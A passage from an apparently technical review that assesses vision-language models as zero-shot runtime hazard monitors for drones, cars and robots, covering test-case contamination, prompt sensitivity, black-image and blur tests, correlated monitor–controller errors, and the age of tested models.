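If each of the first four premises held independently for 90 per cent of hazards, the model would have a sound basis for its verdict on only about 66 per cent of hazards ($0.9^4$). The last premise matters because a monitor adds safety only where the controller would have gone wrong.

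### Broad training and famous test cases

Pretraining data include plenty of fires, even though the drone's records have none. Elhafsi and colleagues say their intuition was that so much recorded human experience would help with scenarios a robot has never encountered. Their driving test supports this, since the language model caught every anomaly when given perfect object lists.

The best-known test cases were public before anyone used them as tests. Elhafsi and colleagues cite a news article and an online video for the truck carrying traffic lights and the stop sign on a billboard. Training data for a model built today could also include their 2023 paper, which explains the right answers. The 12 driving cases that Loukas and colleagues collected in 2025 are also publicly reported failures. None of these tests measures how much earlier exposure to the cases raised the scores.

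Exposure helps a car that meets such a truck, because the model's knowledge is useful wherever it came from. It becomes a problem when engineers use the detection rate on famous cases to estimate the rate for hazards nobody has written about. Exposure also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. GPT-4o missed most of the billboard stop signs in the 2025 CARLA test, although the case had been public for years.

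The driving clips of Adejumo and colleagues give a rough idea of how much familiarity can matter. Their fine-tuned model was about 20 percentage points more accurate when the training and test sets shared scenarios. Contamination probably causes a smaller gap in a zero-shot test, because a news story somewhere in the pretraining data is a much weaker form of exposure than training on labelled variants. Each of the 112 scenarios is tagged as either derived from a documented incident or invented, so researchers could check for contamination more directly by comparing a model's accuracy on the two groups. The comparison would be imperfect, because many of the invented cases use the same tricks as the documented ones, such as a picture of a hazard in place of a real one.

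### Applying general knowledge to one scene

A model can contain the relevant fact and still not use it. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that edits hazards into real driving images, provides some evidence that zero-shot models do use such facts. The seven driving planners it tested often steered into the hazard area or passed too close to it. A "Reminder Agent" then examined each scene and briefly recorded whether a hazard was present, what type it was and which general strategy to follow. The agent wasn't trained on labelled examples, but its reminders improved the choice of strategy and reduced the number of missing or overly weak warnings. However, it worked from a shared list of hazard types, so it didn't have to recognise an unlisted kind of danger.

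Choosing the right action is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Before their main test, Adejumo and colleagues compared eight models on 72 clips. Each model had to say what the car should do before the video showed what the car did. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, named the required action in 31 clips under strict scoring and in 46 under a looser standard. Under strict scoring, a small NVIDIA model tuned for driving was right in 18, the average expected from choosing randomly among the four possible actions, and a larger version of that model was right in 8.

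The study by Loukas and colleagues shows a similar weakness with real photographs. All four language models received the same description of each scene, so differences between their verdicts come from the models. The table shows each model's confidence that the scene was anomalous in four of the 12 cases, and in how many of the 12 that confidence exceeded 50 per cent.

| Case | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
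|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertisement showing cyclists on the back of a vehicle | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Lines of road salt that resemble lane markings | 85% | 15% | 70% | 86% |
| Picture of a road on a panel across the real road | 90% | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Pedestrian dummy hidden behind a spray of water | 85% | 70% | 92% | 85% |
| Cases above 50% (of 12) | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

A qualitative study of this size can show that a type of error occurs. For example, three of the four models gave the cyclist advertisement a confidence of 10 per cent or less. The study can't rank the models, because the 95 per cent Wilson intervals for the best result (65 to 99 per cent) and the worst (39 to 86 per cent) overlap widely. Adding more cases chosen in the same way wouldn't give a detection rate for the road either, since the researchers picked situations in which automated cars had already failed.

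The confidence figures are also hard to interpret. Loukas and colleagues write that Mixtral classified every case as anomalous, including the two to which it gave a confidence of 5 per cent. In those two cases, a program would raise an alarm if it used the label but not if it used the number. Even if the label and the number agreed, they would not determine how the car should respond. It should ignore the painted cyclists and stop for the dummy, although "anomaly" is the right label for both.

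*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) offers one explanation for such lapses. It argues that models given a specific task leave out safety-critical signals they could otherwise report. A driving model asked to report on lanes and the car ahead would therefore underreport other hazards. Similarly, a drone's monitor might correctly answer a question about birds on the pad but not mention the fire. Engineers can add an open question about any other danger, but open questions also prompt irrelevant alarms, such as the earlier objection to a building beside the road.

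### Sensitivity to wording

Elhafsi and colleagues reversed two verdicts just by reordering the objects in the prompt. Adejumo and colleagues found that, on 235 clips, their instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures raised the accuracy of one-step judgements from 56.2 to 62.1 per cent when the model answered directly, and from 62.1 to 74.5 per cent when it reasoned first.

Part of that gain may be luck, since they chose the wording using the same clips. Randomness in the model's output seems to have a smaller effect. The two-stage monitor was right on 68, 68 and 64 of 80 clips in three runs with different random seeds.

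Engineers can choose a prompt's instructions once, test them thoroughly and never change them, but the scene description is different every time. The order and phrasing of the objects depend on the detector, so the instructions still have to work with many descriptions of the same scene.

### Answers that don't depend on the image

Even when a VLM receives the image itself, its answer may depend very little on what the image shows. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 12 VLMs questions about driving scenes, then replacing the images with black ones. The table shows accuracy on two types of multiple-choice question for three of the models.

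| | Perception, real image | Perception, black image | Car's next behaviour, real image | Car's next behaviour, black image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| Random choice | 33% | – | 25% | – |

GPT-4o did as well on the perception questions without an image as with one, even though the researchers favoured questions that it could interpret from a single frame. The questions named a camera and the object's position in its image, which allowed some good guesses. For instance, a car seen by the front camera is usually going straight ahead. People scored 93.3 per cent, so the images contained much more information than GPT-4o's answers reflected.

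The result doesn't hold for every model. Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy on the perception questions fell by more than 36 percentage points, to below chance, when the image was replaced with a black one, so its answers to those questions did depend on what the image showed. It may have scored below chance because it declined to answer some questions, which would be the right response to a black image but is scored here as an error.

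The problem was even harder to see with open questions. When another language model graded GPT-4o's answers to planning questions, the average score was 75.8 out of 100 with real images and 73.2 with black images. Advice such as keeping a safe distance is plausible in almost any scene, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the model has detected the fire on the pad.

GPT-4o also made spatial errors. When asked which way a pedestrian was moving, it sometimes relied on the pedestrian's position in the image instead of the direction they were facing. A landing decision can also depend on spatial judgement, since a chair is dangerous on the pad but not beside it.

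### Fog, dirt and blurred regions

Xie and colleagues also degraded the images in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, water on the lens and a failed camera. People's score on questions about the car's next behaviour fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's hardly changed, from 45.4 to 44.3. With black images, GPT-4o scored higher still, at 50.0. This suggests that its score held steady because its answers don't depend much on the image, not because it would be a robust monitor.

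GPT-4o did respond when the question mentioned the problem, and its accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points in darkness and with failed cameras. Some of the models' answers were that the image was too poor to judge. The lower accuracy may be an improvement, because a drone can hover if the answer is "cannot tell", whereas a confident wrong answer gives it no reason to. Engineers could therefore run a simple image-quality check and add its result to the prompt. They shouldn't rely on the VLM for that check, because when GPT-4o was asked directly what was wrong with the image, it chose the right answer for 57 per cent of the weather effects but only 29 per cent of the external disturbances, such as water or an obstacle on the lens.

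The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found a related problem in six open VLMs, some of them newer, on general visual questions unrelated to driving. For each question $q$ about an image $x$, a program located the relevant region and blurred it, giving a new image $x_\sigma$. The measure is how far the model's probabilities for its next word moved:

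$$\mathrm{VSI}=\sum_w p(w\mid x,q)\,\ln\frac{p(w\mid x,q)}{p(w\mid x_\sigma,q)}$$

The value is zero if blurring makes no difference. It was below 0.05 for 40 to 97 per cent of the samples, depending on the model and benchmark. Zhang reports a comparison with blurring the whole image for one model, and there blurring the whole image nearly always had a larger effect on the same questions.

The probabilities can change even when VSI is below 0.05. If the probability of "hazard" falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and that of "safe" rises by the same amount, VSI is only 0.037. A drone that diverts when the probability of a hazard is at least 1 per cent would divert at either value. If the probability fell from 0.03 to 0.005, the drone would no longer divert, yet VSI would be even lower, at about 0.03. The measure can therefore miss changes that matter for rare hazards and exaggerate how often the region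 was irrelevant to the answer.

Zhang also tested where the information was lost. On 83 samples with low VSI, a simple classifier given the output of each model's vision network could tell blurred from clear images with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy. The model's top answer changed on only 2 to 11 per cent of these samples. Zhang concludes that the vision network's output reflects the change but the language part loses it. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because detecting blur is easier than identifying the object under it. Low sensitivity also isn't always a sign of error. For Qwen3-VL, the least sensitive fifth of samples had a higher error rate than the most sensitive fifth on one benchmark (10.5 per cent against none) and a lower rate on another (15 against 25 per cent).

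The way a program presents an image can affect the verdict even when it adds no information. When Adejumo and colleagues enlarged their video frames from 832 by 480 pixels to 1248 by 720, the number of correct verdicts rose from 44 to 53 out of 72. Doubling the frame rate didn't help. For some questions, however, a single frame is not enough. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, like GPT-4o, failed Sentinel's box-closing test when given one image, accepting at most 7 per cent of successful runs.

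### Information about the machine

Engineers can describe the specific drone in the prompt, and a planner like AESOP's can determine which fallbacks are within reach, so the model doesn't have to. This is the strongest argument for the fourth premise, because it replaces the model's general assumptions about drones with facts about the one being flown.

It works less well for the machine's weaknesses. In the 2023 driving test, the language model accepted a stop sign on a billboard as normal because cars should obey stop signs. That is true of cars in general, but the model failed to account for the fact that this car also obeyed pictures of stop signs. Elhafsi and colleagues acknowledge that instructions and worked examples convey a system's abilities only indirectly and incompletely. Engineers have to write them for each system, may overlook something, and must revise them whenever the software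 changes. If an update enables the drone's landing software to avoid parked drones, an old prompt will cause needless diversions. If a motor wears out, then with the same prompt the model may approve a landing that the drone can no longer carry out.

Even the engineers may not know which weaknesses to list for an end-to-end controller. The robot arm in the 2023 study often failed for no visible reason, and no list of known weaknesses would have covered those failures. Elhafsi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the particular system, or having it reason about the system's states and actions as well as the scene. Fine-tuning gives up zero-shot judgement, and reasoning about states and actions makes the monitor depend more on the controller, so the two could make the same mistakes.

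### Failing together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone meets 1,000 hazards. Its controller mishandles 200 of them and its monitor misses 100. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, they coincide in 20 cases. If they have a correlation $\rho$, the probability that both occur is

$$P(\text{both})=p_c\,p_m+\rho\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)\,p_m(1-p_m)},$$

where $p_c=0.2$ is the controller's error rate and $p_m=0.1$ is the monitor's. With $\rho=0.4$, this is $0.02+0.4\times0.12=0.068$, or 68 cases. The monitor still misses only 10 per cent of all hazards, but it now misses 34 per cent of those that the controller mishandles. A test of the monitor alone would not show the difference.

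The concern is greatest when the monitor and controller share a pretrained model. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$, for example, is built on the VLM PaliGemma. No published work appears to measure how often a zero-shot VLM and a VLA built on it fail in the same situations. The closest evidence comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who trained their progress readout on the internal activations of several models and used each version to detect $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures in simulation.

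| Source of the activations | AUROC for $\pi_{0.5}$'s failures |
|---|---:|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ itself | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma, on which $\pi_{0.5}$ is built | 0.88 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned on these tasks | 0.81 |
| Robometer, as supplied | 0.61 |

The failures were detectable despite the shared origin, and a separate model trained on robot videos did worse at detecting them. But these readouts aren't zero-shot, and because they compare progress with elapsed time, they can reveal a stalled robot even if the activations misrepresent the scene. It would be harder to detect the failure of a drone that mistakes burning debris for a landing mark and descends on schedule.

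Tests of text models suggest that related models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models, drawn from a large set, on questions that both got wrong. A Llama vision model and a related text-only Llama gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. On four-option questions, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

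Buying the monitor from a different company may not solve the problem. In the same study, a Google model and a model from Writer, a company with no publicly stated connection to Google, agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting probably exaggerates the similarity, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

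Models may be more independent of each other on visual tasks than on text. *SEAM* (2025) poses the same problems as text and as images. Models from different companies gave the same answer 64 to 75 per cent of the time on the text versions and much less often on the images. But the lower agreement could reflect more errors of different kinds, and it doesn't show how often two models miss the same hazard. Zhang's results suggest less independence. VLMs tended to be insensitive to the blurred region on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 between model families and 0.51 within them. These figures measure correlation in how much the answers depend on the image, not in errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula above.

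A monitor and a controller can also fail together without shared training. If both use the same camera, dirt on the lens affects both. Mahato and Ren covered part of OpenVLA's image, and a VLM given the same image would have lost the same part of the scene. A second camera or a different kind of sensor would help more here than a second model.

The controller and the VLM judge also share the instruction as an input. *OGAM* (2026) reports that four robot controllers completed all ten tasks with the standard instructions. When only the wording changed, the success rate was 48 per cent for OpenVLA and 92 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$. A VLM needs the same instruction to judge the robot's progress, so an ambiguous phrase could mislead both the VLM and the controller.

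Footage of the car's response may also bias the verdict. When Adejumo and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-38B the whole clip, including the response, it correctly named 39 of 72 required actions, up from 22. InternVL may have partly inferred the right action from what the car did. The later frames may instead have shown the hazard more clearly, but the best Qwen model gained nothing from them. A monitor that infers the right action from the car's behavior will tend to approve the controller's mistakes.

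These risks must be weighed against the failures that monitors miss when they use only the controller's internal signals. The monitor in *OGAM* checks whether the controller's attention is on the right object. It stopped 87 to 100 per cent of failed runs and only 3 to 5 per cent of successful ones, but most of the failures it missed were physical, such as when the robot attended to the right object and then failed to grasp it. Seligmann and colleagues recommend adding a VLM to their own monitor to catch a different kind of failure, in which the controller ignores its instruction without showing any sign of trouble. A VLM doesn't have to be fully independent to catch some of these cases, but only a test that counts joint failures can show how many it catches.

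### How old the tested models are

A natural reply to most of these objections is that newer models make fewer mistakes. The published tests can't settle this, because they lag behind the newest models. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* appeared in March 2026, but all three VLMs it tests are from 2024. The newest model in the driving tests, Qwen3.8-27B, is from 2026 but is a fairly small open model.

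Among recent hazard tests, *GuardianBench* (2026) covers the strongest commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark pairs the same scene with different instructions to a robot. When it was published in August, these models were already most of a year old, and their developers have since released stronger ones. There seems to be no published test of the leading commercial models of 2026 as runtime monitors.

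In *GuardianBench*, stronger general models missed more hazards than a weaker one at default settings, which gives little reason to assume that general progress solves the problem. GPT-5.2 classified 1,258 unsafe cases as safe, Claude Opus 4.5 1,030 and Gemini 3 Pro 918, while Gemma 3, a small open model with 12 billion parameters, did so for only 648. Gemma isn't necessarily the better judge, because a model that answers "unsafe" more often misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms.

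As models improve, the case that the monitor and controller fail independently could also weaken. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. If the same holds when models judge scenes, a newer monitor would miss fewer hazards, but a newer controller would be more likely to mishandle the hazards the monitor still missed.
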